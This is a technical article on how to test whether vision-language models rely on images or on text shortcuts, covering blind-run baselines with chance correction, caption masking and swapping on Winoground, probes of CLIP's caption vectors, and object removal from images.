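The four models averaged 70–80% across the six benchmarks. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99% and were highest for the medical ones.

The models' responses rarely mentioned that the image was missing. On a separate set of 200 questions sent without images, the models described details of the imaginary picture more than 60% of the time on average. One gave a car's number plate, and another transcribed a handwritten note.

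GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks compared when the prompt stated that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt was unchanged. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, accuracy was higher with the unchanged prompt in 23 subject categories and with the guessing prompt in 5. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model picks up hidden patterns in the questions when it proceeds as if an image were there, and becomes more cautious when it has to guess. They did not test this explanation, and the comparison covers only one model. Still, benchmark developers often use a guessing prompt to find questions that need no image, and this result suggests that they miss some.

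Without images, Gemini-3-Pro scored higher when the prompt named the benchmark, possibly because it had learned the benchmark's patterns in training. The runs with and without the image should therefore use the same prompt wording, preferably without the benchmark's name.

### Why the ratio needs a correction for chance

The mirage score treats every correct blind answer as a sign that the text gives the answer away. But some of those answers are luck. Take a model that chooses between two captions and gets 60% right with the image and 50% without it. The ratio is 83%, although the model learned nothing from the text. Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies fixes this:

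corrected score = (blind accuracy − chance) ÷ (full accuracy − chance)

For this model the corrected score is zero. A score of 1 means that the image adds nothing to the model's accuracy.

Two other studies show how much the correction can matter. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) presents PoVisLE, a set of questions about images from Polish culture, and reports blind results separately for yes/no, multiple-choice and open questions. On multiple-choice questions, the model sees the options in every rotated order and gets credit only if it is right each time, which lowers the chance level to 0.38%. *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes* (2025) reports the average of GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro on spatial questions, which are closer to questions about relations.

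The table gives the values of both formulas for these results and for the counts that Asadi and colleagues published. The calculations assume that every MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM question has five options and every MMMU-Pro question has four.

| Model and test | Chance | Blind | Full | Ratio | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
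| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini-3-Pro, MicroVQA | 20% | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4, PoVisLE yes/no | 50% | 52.2% | 78.7% | 66% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4, PoVisLE multiple choice | 0.4% | 24.0% | 62.5% | 38% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4, PoVisLE open | 0% | 7.6% | 56.6% | 13% | 13% |
| Two-model average, spatial questions | 37.4% | 53.8% | 58.8% | 91% | 77% |

By the ratio, PoVisLE's yes/no questions leak the most of its three formats, but after the correction they leak the least and the multiple-choice questions leak the most. The spatial questions leak a lot with or without the correction. On those questions, the two models got most of their advantage over chance without any image, and the images added only 5 points.

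The correction lowers the figures for GPT-5.1 but leaves them substantial, so the main finding of *Mirage* holds in a weaker form. Asadi and colleagues also write that blind accuracy exceeded the gain from the images for every model and benchmark, but their own counts include exceptions. Gemini-3-Pro got 32.1% of MicroVQA right blind and gained another 36.7 points from the images. On MedXpertQA-MM, it got 37.9% right blind and gained 39.9 points.

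Chance also complicates the team's remedy, which is to delete every question that any of the tested models answered correctly without the image. If three models guessed independently at random among five options, the filter would still delete 49% of the questions. It actually deleted 74–77%. GPT-5.1 then scored 15.4%, below chance, on the remaining MicroVQA questions with images. The filter had kept only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, so the model was wrong again whenever it repeated its earlier answer.

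The corrected score becomes unstable when full accuracy is close to chance, and refusals can push it below zero. It also assumes that all options are equally likely to be right. If 60% of the answers are "yes", a model can beat the 50% chance level by always saying "yes". It's best to report the accuracy of always giving the same answer separately, since that is a shortcut too.

### When the model has to write the answer

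A June 2026 benchmark seems to contradict *Mirage*. For *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 images from 21 existing datasets. They kept each image's original question and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four harder ones, the last from the image alone. This set also covers visual questions in general, and 94 of its images are in a category for spatial and scene reasoning.

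Without the images, six open models with 4 to 11 billion parameters got 1–9% of the questions right. Even on the original questions, accuracy dropped from 40–69% with the images to 5–9% without them. Singla and colleagues conclude that nobody can answer these questions from the text alone.

*Mirage* used large commercial models and mostly multiple-choice questions. Singla and colleagues used small models that wrote their own answers, which made lucky guesses rare, and had a language model compare those answers with the correct ones. They did not run the commercial models without the image, because of the cost.

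PoVisLE helps separate these explanations because the same models answered in all three formats. On its open questions without images, GPT-5.4 got 7.6% right, Claude Sonnet 5 got 1.0%, and Qwen3.5-397B, the best model on the benchmark, got 12.1%. So large models can also score close to zero when they have to write the answer. Format probably explains much of the contrast, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because Kołos and colleagues had rewritten or removed questions that models could answer from the text.

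A ratio can also be high because a model does badly with the images, and correcting for chance doesn't solve this problem. On the new questions written from the image alone, Phi-4 Multimodal scored 10.0% with images and 3.0% without. Its ratio is therefore 30%, more than twice GPT-5.4's on the open PoVisLE questions. A ratio should always appear next to the two accuracies used to calculate it.

### Training a text-only model on the test

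A model that fails blind may fail only because it has not yet learned the test's habits. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, therefore train a language model on the benchmark itself, as an audit before release:

1. Divide the questions into five parts.
2. Train the model on the questions, options and correct answers of four parts, without images.
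3. Score it on the fifth part, and repeat until every part has had its turn.
4. Subtract the score the same model had before training. The difference is what the test's own patterns teach.

Questions that share an image should go into the same part. Otherwise the model may learn a fact about the scene from one question and use it to answer another.

The team used Qwen2-7B. CV-Bench and VSI-Bench, the two benchmarks with template questions, include questions about where objects are relative to each other. MMMU and MMStar cover visual questions in general.

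| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% | 13.1 |
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7% | 42.7% | 17.9 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5% | 39.1% | 13.6 |
| MMStar | 24.2% | 29.5% | 5.4 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2% | 33.6% | −0.7 |

Without images, the untrained model scores near 25% on both MMStar and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so an ordinary blind run doesn't distinguish the two. Training raises the score two and a half times as much on VSI-Bench as on MMStar. On MMMU, GPT-4o gets 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions right without images, but training on the questions barely improves Qwen2-7B's score. The blind success on MMMU seems to come from general knowledge.

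In some of the patterns, an object's name predicts the answer. When a CV-Bench question asks which of two objects is closer and one of them is a set of books, the books are the answer in 60 of 64 cases. A bookcase is one of the two objects in 42 of these questions and is never the answer. A model that has learned this can answer correctly without judging distance.

Models can learn such patterns without access to the test, because training questions from the same templates contain them too. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, on 10,000 questions made the same way as VSI-Bench's. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. In a more extreme case, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the frontier models and outscored radiologists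 by more than 10% on average.

Designers can remove the questions that models can answer without the image, but this changes the test. Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules to remove 54% of VSI-Bench. The trained LLaVA-Video-7B's score then dropped from 44.7% to 32.0% without the video and from 57.1% to 48.7% with it. The gap between the two scores widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing as many questions at random left it at 12.4. However, the rules removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones, so scores on the filtered set are not comparable with scores on the original.

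## Masking, swapping and replacing words in the caption

A tester can also keep the image and change the caption. For a photograph of a man riding a horse, captioned "a man is riding a horse", the tester can mask one or both nouns, swap them, or delete or replace the relation. The change in the model's score is a clue to which words the model was using.

### What each edit should do

Three hypothetical models score captions for this photograph. The first reads relations, so it compares the whole statement with the image. The second ignores word order and checks each word against the image separately. The third recognises the objects but judges the relation only by the object-pair prior. The table gives the expected change in each model's score.

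| Edit | Edited caption | Reads relations | Ignores word order | Follows the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the subject | something is riding a horse | Small fall | Small fall | Small fall, since "riding" is common with "horse" |
| Mask the object | a man is riding something | Small fall | Small fall | Larger fall, since men do many other things |
| Mask both | something is riding something | Moderate fall, though the caption is still true | Large fall, since only "riding" is left | Large fall, since there is no pair to look up |
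| Swap the two | a horse is riding a man | Large fall | No change | Large fall |
| Remove the relation | a man and a horse | Small fall, since the caption is vaguer | Small fall | Little change |
| Change the relation | a man is leading a horse | Large fall | Fall, if it can recognise riding | Fall that depends only on the counts |

Masking does not distinguish the three models well. Removing a noun lowers all of their scores, which shows only that the models used the noun, as any model that recognises objects should.

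Swapping the two nouns in a caption exposes a model that ignores word order. But a model that guesses the relation from the objects can still reject "a horse riding a man", because horses hardly ever ride men. ARO's implausible foils have the same weakness. Nouns that are plausible in either order make a better test, such as a dog and a cat, since either may chase the other.

Changing the relation word in the caption can identify a model that follows the prior, but only if the test includes a second photograph in which the rarer relation is true. When the second photograph shows a man leading a horse, a model that reads relations switches to "leading", while a model that follows the prior still chooses "riding".

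### Removing the relation and keeping the nouns

Researchers tried this edit well before today's models, on systems that locate the things a phrase describes. *Revisiting Visual Grounding* (Conser, Hahn and colleagues, 2019) recounts a 2018 result by Cirik and colleagues on Google-Ref, a dataset of referring expressions (phrases that single out one object in a photograph). A system that predicted only the object's category, ignoring relations and attributes, still did well.

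Conser and colleagues examined a 2015 system that ranks images by how well they fit a query such as "standing man wearing shirt". They compared it with a baseline that used only the object names in the query. For each name, the baseline took the image region that an object classifier was most confident about. Over 150 queries, the system and the baseline ranked the correct images almost equally well.

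A steady score like this can mean that the dataset doesn't require the relation, or that the system's relation component contributes nothing. The team found evidence of both. From a sample, they estimated that in at least half of the queries, the relation wasn't needed to pick out the right objects in some correct images, for example because there was only one man and one shirt, or because there were several tires that were all on the road. For more than 90% of the queries, the system's score with the relation component was close to a linear function of its score without it.

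To separate the two causes, the team wrote seven cleaner queries, such as "person on horse", and corrected their labels. The baseline still matched the full system, which suggests that the relation component was weak. But a system can still guess the relation in these queries from the two objects, unless the competing images show the same objects in a different relation, such as a person standing next to a horse.

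### Replacing the relation or the subject

In *Probing Conceptual Understanding of Large Visual-Language Models*, Schiappa, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) made foils from nearly 100,000 Visual Genome images by replacing one part of a true subject-relation-object triplet. In one version, they replaced the relation with one that never occurs with that subject and object in the dataset. In another, they replaced the subject with one that never occurs with that relation and object. Ten models, including CLIP, BLIP and SigLIP (a later two-encoder model like CLIP), then chose between the true caption and the foil.

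The models were less confident in the true caption when the altered caption changed the relation than when it changed the subject. This is consistent with the models mainly checking objects, because a new subject is usually something that is not in the photograph.

The result is not evidence that the models followed the object-pair prior. These foils were all chosen to have a count of zero in the frequency table, so a model that followed the table would have confidently rejected them. Some of the foils may also have been true, because many of the dataset's 2,456 relation labels are close in meaning and annotators leave out many true relations. Testers should have a person check a sample of such foils before treating low confidence as a failure.

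### Winoground and the group score

Swapped captions are a better test when each is true of some image. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) has 400 items, each with two images and a matching caption for each image. The two captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Four experts wrote the captions and chose the photographs.

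Write s₁₂ for the model's score for image 1 with caption 2, and so on, where caption 1 belongs to image 1 and caption 2 to image 2. Each item then counts as right or wrong on three measures:

- Text score: the model picks the right caption for each image, so s₁₁ > s₁₂ and s₂₂ > s₂₁.
- Image score: the model picks the right image for each caption, so s₁₁ > s₂₁ and s₂₂ > s₁₂.
- Group score: all four comparisons are right.

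A model that ignores word order gets every item wrong on the group score, because it gives both captions the same score and a tie in the text comparison counts as wrong. A model that rates captions only by their plausibility also gets every item wrong, because it scores the same caption higher for both images.

Crowd workers who judged one image and one caption at a time reached a group score of 85.5%. The best of the 2022 models, VinVL, reached 14.5%, and CLIP reached 8.0%.

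These figures cover more than relations between a subject and an object. In 141 items the two captions exchange noun phrases, the closest match to swapping subject and object. Another 233 items rearrange verbs, adjectives, prepositions or adverbs, and 26 do both, such as "fire truck" and "truck fire". *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the items needed complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording. A model can therefore fail an item for reasons that have little to do with the relation.

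### Why the chance level is one in six

If a model assigns the four scores at random, independently and without ties, the chance level for the text score is ½ × ½ = ¼, because it requires two comparisons that share no scores. The same holds for the image score.

The chance level for the group score is higher than 1/16, the product of the chance levels for the text and image scores, because the text and image comparisons use the same four numbers. If s₁₁ is greater than s₁₂, it is probably high, so it is more likely to be greater than s₂₁ as well.

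The four comparisons together require both correct scores, s₁₁ and s₂₂, to be higher than both wrong ones. If the scores are random, each of the six possible pairs of scores is equally likely to be the top two, and only one of those pairs is right. The chance level is therefore 1/6, or 16.7%, the figure that Thrush and colleagues give.

A chance level of 1/16 would be correct for a different procedure, in which the model makes four separate choices and guesses each one independently. It would also be correct if the model answered "yes" or "no" at random, with equal probability, for each pairing of image and caption. A tester should calculate the chance level for the procedure used.

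All the 2022 models scored below chance, which is 16.7%. A model falls below chance if it strongly prefers one image or one caption whatever it is paired with, so these scores don't show that the models had the relations backwards. On items whose two photographs came from the same series, most of the models had a group score of zero, and Thrush and colleagues infer that these models always chose the same image or the same caption.

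### The GroupMatch proposal

A model can fail the group score even though its scores contain the right information. Suppose they look like this:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Image 2 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The model picks the right caption for each image. But image 1 scores higher than image 2 with both captions, so the model also picks image 1 for caption 2, and the item counts as wrong.

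Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, propose to compare whole assignments instead. Their measure, GroupMatch, counts an item as right if

s₁₁ + s₂₂ > s₁₂ + s₂₁

Here 0.59 is greater than 0.57, so the item passes. Each side of the inequality contains each image and each caption once, so a general tendency to score one image or caption higher cancels out. The comparison then depends only on how the images and captions are paired.

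Every item that passes the group score also passes GroupMatch, so a model's GroupMatch score can never be lower than its group score. The chance level is also much higher under GroupMatch. Zhu and colleagues prove that for k images and k captions, chance is (k − 1)! ÷ (2k − 1)! under the group score and 1 ÷ k! under GroupMatch. With two images and two captions, chance is 1/6 under the group score and 1/2 under GroupMatch.

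| Model | Group score | GroupMatch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7% | 50% |
| CLIP-B16 | 7.3% | 60.0% |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8% | 91.4% |

SigLIP rises from 10.3% to 67.0%, which is still only about a third of the way from chance to a perfect score. GPT-4.1 gets 83% of the way. The small models' scores therefore contain some information about which caption goes with which image, but a preference for one image or caption usually outweighs it. In Zhou's excavator tests, a constant bias similarly outweighed the models' information about distance.

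Zhu and colleagues also train the model on the assignments it has just chosen, without the correct answers, until its ordinary group score equals its GroupMatch score. On this basis they report that GPT-4.1 surpasses the human score of 85.5%. The comparison favors the model, because GroupMatch uses the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two images. The crowd workers saw one image and one caption at a time, and Thrush and colleagues expected people to do much better if they saw both images and both captions together.

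The group score is closer to what a user would experience, because in ordinary use a model gets one image and one caption, and the preferences hurt its performance there. GroupMatch is better for finding out whether the scores contain any information about the relation.

### Masking and swapping on Winoground

Bhattacharya's *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (March 2026) applied the first four edits to Winoground. A parser found the subject and object in each caption, and the models scored the edited captions against the original images. The table gives the group scores.

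| Caption | CLIP | BLIP | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.0% | 20.0% | 27.5% | 62.8% |
| Subjects masked | 7.8% | 15.8% | 18.0% | 45.0% |
| Objects masked | 5.3% | 13.3% | 9.0% | 33.8% |
| Both masked | 2.5% | 7.3% | 4.5% | 22.3% |
| Subject and object swapped | 7.5% | 15.3% | 20.3% | 43.0% |

Bhattacharya concludes that Qwen3-VL relies most on object identity and sentence structure, because the model's score falls furthest. Bhattacharya interprets the fall after swapping as a sign that the model is partially sensitive to who does what to whom.

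The size of the drops only weakly supports the comparison between models, because Qwen3-VL had the highest original score and so the most room to drop. With objects masked, it keeps 54% of that score, while LLaVA keeps 33% of its own. Bhattacharya also gives the chance level as 6.3% (1/16), but the correct level is 16.7%. CLIP's 9.0% therefore looks slightly better than guessing when it is well below chance.

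#### Masking can make the two captions identical

The two captions of a Winoground item share their nouns, so masking both nouns can make the captions identical. In the lightbulb item, each caption becomes "something surrounding something". The model must then give them equal scores, so every text comparison is a tie and the item counts as wrong however well the model reads relations. Masking only the first noun in each caption avoids this, because "something surrounding a lightbulb" and "something surrounding some plants" still fit different images.

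Sometimes the masked captions differ in wording but not in meaning. For example, masking the nouns in "a man sits and a dog stands" and "a man stands and a dog sits" gives "something sits and something stands" and "something stands and something sits". A model that understands both perfectly therefore has no reason to prefer either.

Qwen3-VL got 22.3% of the items right with both nouns masked, which is 89 of 400, so the captions must still have differed in at least those 89. If masking made the captions identical in all 141 items that exchange noun phrases, and the model had originally got 62.8% of these right, the ties alone would have lowered its accuracy by 22 percentage points, more than half of the observed fall of 40.5. The true share could be smaller or larger, because Bhattacharya does not report in the text or tables how many pairs became identical.

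#### A perfect reader should reverse its choices after a swap

Swapping causes a different problem because it can change the correct answers. If the tester exchanges subject and object in both captions of the lightbulb item, caption 1 becomes the old caption 2, and caption 2 becomes the old caption 1. A model that reads relations perfectly should now match each caption to the other image, but it will be marked wrong if the tester still scores it against the original answers. The swap doesn't change the score of a model that ignores word order.

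Bhattacharya doesn't state in the text or tables whether the correct answers were reversed for swapped items, so the fall from 62.8% to 43.0% is ambiguous. If they were reversed, the fall shows that Qwen3-VL handles the new captions worse. If they weren't, some of the fall is what correct reading would produce, and a larger fall would have been better.

They also don't say how many captions the parser managed to change. "Fire truck" has no subject and object to exchange, and an unchanged item keeps its original score. If a share f of the items changed, and these were as easy as the rest to begin with,

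overall score = (1 − f) × original score + f × score on the changed items

If half of the items changed, Qwen3-VL's score on them would be about 23%. If 32% changed, the score would be zero, which is what a perfect reader would get when scored against the old answers. Noun-phrase exchanges make up 35% of Winoground, so this explanation is possible, but the closeness of 32% and 35% could be a coincidence.

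The paper also describes Qwen3-VL's score in one place as the similarity of two vectors and in another as the probability of answering "yes", so it is unclear which one it used. The two can behave quite differently.

#### How to run these edits so that the result can be read

1. Parse every caption, and record whether the parser found a subject and an object. Report how many captions changed.
2. Replace a hidden noun with "something" or "someone" instead of deleting it. This keeps the sentence grammatical.
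3. Compare the two edited captions of each item. Set aside pairs that now have the same wording or the same meaning.
4. Work out the correct answers again for swapped captions. If the new caption 1 equals the old caption 2, reverse them. For other items, a person has to judge whether each new caption fits either image.
5. Mask the same number of other words as a control, because a damaged caption may lower the score whichever words are missing.
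6. Compare the scores before and after the edit on the same items.

Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt (2021), in *What Vision-Language Models 'See' when they See Scenes*, show another way to check whether damaged grammar affects the score. They deleted noun phrases from captions that listed objects, and measured how often CLIP still preferred the shortened caption to a description of the scene, such as "the picture is shot in a baseball field". On one set of photographs, the rate fell from 95.7% to 67.2% after the deletions. An automatic grammar rating of the shortened captions correlated only weakly with CLIP's scores (r = 0.1), so broken grammar probably explains little of the fall.

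### Following one changed relation word

The edits so far test the model's final choice. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (October 2026), Garg and Shani instead change one relation word in a caption and check whether the model's internal representation of the text changes to match.

The CASP-VL benchmark takes its relations from Visual Genome and puts them into template sentences such as "A cup is on a table." Most captions contain five such sentences, all about the same image. In 1,491 items, the edit replaces one spatial relation with another, such as "on" with "beneath". In another 2,400 items, it changes a color.

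The measurement uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's internal vectors:

1. Run the original captions through CLIP's text encoder, and keep the vector that CLIP uses for the whole caption.
2. Train the probe to name the relation from this vector, using original captions only.
3. Give the probe the vectors of edited captions, from images it did not see in training.
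4. Count how often it names the new relation, and subtract the chance level.

Garg and Shani call the result EICS, for Evaluation-Invariant Concept Stability:

EICS = share of edited captions for which the probe names the new relation − 1 ÷ number of relations

With 16 relations, a score of zero means chance and the maximum is 0.938. The baseline is the same kind of probe trained on a bag of words, which is a count of each word in the caption.

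| What the probe receives | Relations: EICS | Relations: share correct | Colors: EICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's vector for the whole caption | +0.070 | 13% | +0.312 |
| Average of CLIP's vectors for all tokens | +0.093 | 16% | +0.309 |
| Bag of words | +0.372 | 43% | +0.332 |
| CLIP's vectors for the edited word's own tokens | +0.930 | 99% | +0.917 |

CLIP's caption vector is nearly as good as the word counts for colors, but for relations it retains less than a fifth of what the word counts provide. Garg and Shani conclude that CLIP encodes the relation word at that word's position but loses most of this information when it summarises the caption in one vector. The +0.930 shows only that the word can be identified at its own position, so they do not take it as evidence that CLIP understands the relation.

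The loss matters for a two-encoder model like CLIP, which compares the image only with the caption vector. If that vector doesn't distinguish "on" from "beneath", the match cannot depend on the difference, however good the image encoder is.

### How much of the gap comes from the captions

The loss is probably smaller than the main figures suggest. A caption with five sentences usually contains several relations, and nothing in it marks the one the probe is supposed to identify. Even on the unedited captions, the bag-of-words probe is right only 63% of the time, and the probe on CLIP's vector is right 24% of the time. The probe on the edited word's tokens avoids this problem because the researchers select the right word for it.

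Garg and Shani therefore repeated the test with other kinds of caption. The results below come from one of their five divisions of the data, so the first row differs slightly from the averages above.

| Caption | CLIP | Bag of words | Share kept by CLIP | Share kept for colors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to five template sentences | +0.066 | +0.359 | 18% | 81% |
| The same, rewritten by a language model | +0.065 | +0.438 | 15% | 87% |
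| Short description written by a person | +0.291 | +0.938 | 31% | 97% |
| Only the template sentence with the edit | +0.487 | +0.938 | 52% | 98% |

Given a single sentence, CLIP keeps about half of the information on relations instead of a fifth. Most benchmark captions are a single sentence, so the last two rows better indicate how CLIP would treat them. The gap between relations and colors is still clear, and it is wider for the descriptions that people wrote.

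The set of relation words also affects the result. CASP-VL counts "over" and "above" as different relations, and does the same with "under", "below" and "beneath". When Garg and Shani merged such near-synonyms, CLIP's score on the long captions rose to +0.227, while the bag-of-words score barely changed, at +0.375. But near-synonyms explain only part of CLIP's errors. Most of its wrong answers were spread over relations with other meanings, and even after the merging its score was only about 60% of the bag-of-words score.

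### The nouns that the edit leaves alone

The object-pair prior can also influence the probe. In the original captions, cups and tables usually appear with "on", so the probe can learn to predict "on" when the vector encodes a cup and a table. The edit changes the relation to "beneath" but keeps both objects, so the probe may still predict "on" even if the vector also encodes the new relation.

Garg and Shani found that the probes predicted the old relation more often than chance, by 8 percentage points for CLIP and 12 for the bag of words. They attribute this to the unchanged nouns and note that the effect lowers every EICS score, including the baseline's.

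For CLIP, leftover relation words seem to matter more. In 37% of the edited relation captions, the old relation word still occurs in another sentence. The probe on CLIP's vector predicted the old relation in 26% of the test captions with a leftover word but only 9% of those without one, where chance is about 6%. The nouns alone therefore seem to have little effect. Removing all the items with leftover words and retraining hardly changed the main result, which was then +0.074 for CLIP and +0.366 for the bag of words.

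To exclude the prior, a tester could train the probe on captions in which each pair of nouns occurs equally often with every relation, so that the nouns give no information about the answer. Some captions would be absurd, but this is harmless if the aim is only to find out what the vector contains.

### Who does what to whom

Garg and Shani also tested whether CLIP's caption vector records which noun is the subject. They wrote 1,280 single-sentence captions, 80 for each relation, and made a swapped version of each, so that "cat on mat" became "mat on cat". A probe had to tell the original captions from the swapped ones. A bag of words gets exactly 50% on this test because both versions contain the same words.

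The probe on CLIP's vector got 57.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 53.5% to 61.0%. Leaving out "near", "beside" and "next to", which mean the same with the nouns in either order, lowered this to 55.4%. Even that is probably too high, because the original order is usually the plausible one and the probe may have picked up how odd the swapped captions are rather than which noun is the subject.

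This is consistent with CLIP's low scores on Winoground, where the two captions also contain the same words, and with its results on SugarCrepe in the same paper. CLIP chose the right caption in 69.3% of the items that replace the relation, but in only 61.5% of those that exchange two objects.

A model can score well on a benchmark without producing a faithful caption vector. Of the three two-encoder models, SigLIP had the highest accuracy on SugarCrepe's relation items, at 70.6%, but the lowest EICS for relations, at +0.038. On SugarCrepe, a model only has to choose which of two short captions fits the image better, so a slight difference between the caption vectors is enough to get an item right.

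The finding applies less well to models that generate text. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored +0.115 for relations and +0.143 for colors, but for this model Garg and Shani had to probe the vector of the last token in the prompt, which LLaVA does not use as a summary of the caption. When LLaVA answers, it can also use the vectors of all the earlier tokens, and in LLaVA too the relation word was easy to identify from its own tokens, with a score of at least +0.86.

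## Removing the subject and object from the image

A tester can also leave the caption unchanged and remove objects from the image. If a model still answers "riding" when the horse has been removed, it may have guessed the relation from the object names in the caption. But objects are harder to remove cleanly than words. If the horse is blacked out, its outline and the rider's posture are still visible, so the model could still infer "riding" from the image.

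### Removing nothing, one object or everything

In *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021) used 1,000 photographs in which people had matched each caption's phrases to boxes in the image. They hid the words of each phrase and measured how well five models of the time, including UNITER and LXMERT, could predict them with the image intact, with the object the phrase describes removed, and with the whole image removed. These three conditions are still a good starting plan.

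These models received each photograph as 36 vectors, one for each region from an object detector. To remove a region, the team replaced its vector with the average vector over the evaluation set. The average carries no information about the particular photograph but still resembles an ordinary input.

Detectors often return overlapping regions, so the object can remain visible in a region that the tester has kept. The team therefore removed every region that covered at least half of the object:

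share of the object covered = area of overlap ÷ area of the object's box

The more common measure, intersection over union, divides the overlap by the total area the two boxes cover. Suppose a hat takes up 5% of the box around the man wearing it. The intersection over union is 0.05, so a threshold of 0.5 would keep the man's box, including the hat. The share of the hat covered is 1, so the team's measure removes the man's box too.

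The models predicted the hidden words best with the full image and worst with no image. Removing only the matching object had a small effect compared with removing everything, although one would expect that object to matter most. This is partly because overlapping regions leaked information about the object. When the team lowered the threshold to remove more of these regions, the predictions got worse, and the object then accounted for more of the loss than the rest of the image.

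A text-only model trained on similar captions predicted the hidden words better than the vision-language models did without their images. A vision-language model's score without the image can therefore underestimate how well the hidden words can be predicted from the text alone.

To test a relation in the same way, a tester can hide the word "riding" and remove the man, the horse, both, or the whole image.

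### What each method leaves behind

Today's models usually divide an image into small square patches and turn them into vectors called visual tokens. A tester can edit either the pixels or these tokens. The table lists the methods from coarsest to finest.

| Method | What remains |
|---|---|
| Make the whole image black | Nothing of the scene, but black pixels are evidence that the object is absent |
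| Cover the object's box | The object's position and rough size, and the surroundings |
| Black out only the object's pixels | Its outline and position, and the surroundings |
| Paint the object out | The surroundings, perhaps a shadow, and the pose of the other object |
| Replace it with another object | The surroundings, with something else in its place |
| Set the object's visual tokens to an average | The position of the gap, and any information about the object that the encoder has mixed into other tokens |

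Outlines are a particular problem in tests of relations because a person can recognise riding, for example, from the silhouette of a man above the silhouette of a horse. Painting out the horse removes its outline, but the man's pose, seated in mid-air with his legs apart, still suggests that he was riding something.

### A black image is still evidence

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried several of these edits on seven open models. Their main benchmark, POPE, tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in the image. It doesn't test relations, but the edits work the same way in tests that do.

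For the "no image" condition, the team used a black image, because some models do not accept a prompt without an image. Qwen3-VL-8B got 97% of 300 questions right with the real images and 50% with the black image, which is the score for always answering "no" on this set. When the team added "unknown" as a third option, the model still answered "no" every time.

That answer is correct, since a black image contains no baseball glove. The result therefore doesn't show what the model would guess from the question alone. To test that, a tester should leave the image out wherever the model allows it.

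The choice of fill can greatly change the result. Qwen3-VL-32B never chose "unknown" for a black image, but chose it for 81% of images that were three-quarters random noise. The model seems to treat black as a sign that the object is absent and noise as a sign that the image is unreadable.

### Covering, masking and replacing an object

For the finer edits, Lan and colleagues used 117 images that contain the object in question. One program drew a box around the object, another traced its outline, and Google's Gemini 3 replaced it with an unrelated object. The table gives the share of questions to which each model answered "yes".

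| Model | Original | Pixels masked | Box covered | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

Qwen3-VL-8B still answered "yes" to 94% of the questions after Lan and colleagues masked the object's pixels. They suggest that the surrounding scene may be enough to support the answer. But masking leaves a black shape with the object's exact outline, and the model may be able to identify the object from that.

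Covering the whole box hides the outline, but the model still said "yes" 84% of the time. These answers are not clearly mistakes either, because a black rectangle in a baseball player's hand may well have a glove behind it, and the model had to choose between "yes" and "no".

Replacing the object is the better test because something else is visibly in its place, so the right answer is "no". Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" 34% of the time after the replacement, with a margin of error of about 9 points. It answered "yes" to only 1% of POPE's ordinary questions about absent objects. Either these scenes suggest the missing object far more strongly than ordinary scenes do, or the editing left traces of it.

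Counting answers can also hide a change in the model's confidence. Lan and colleagues measured this with the margin

log P(yes) − log P(no)

The average margin fell from 4.56 for the original images to 2.20 after masking. The odds of a typical "yes" fell from about 96 to 1 down to 9 to 1, even though the answer usually stayed the same. Covering the box or replacing the object lowered them to about 3 to 1.

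Replacing an object works less well for relations, because the relation may still be true afterwards. In an image of a man riding a horse, for example, the man is still riding if the editor replaces the horse with a motorcycle.

### Replacing the visual tokens

Editing the visual tokens leaves the photograph unchanged. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) replaced each token at the object's position with an average token computed from 50,000 other images. They did this between the image encoder and the language model, which in LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 visual tokens per image.

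The team used COCO photographs with a single small object of the chosen kind. The table gives the share of LLaVA-1.5's correct answers that became wrong.

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Describing the image | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| With one ring of neighbours | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| With two rings | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
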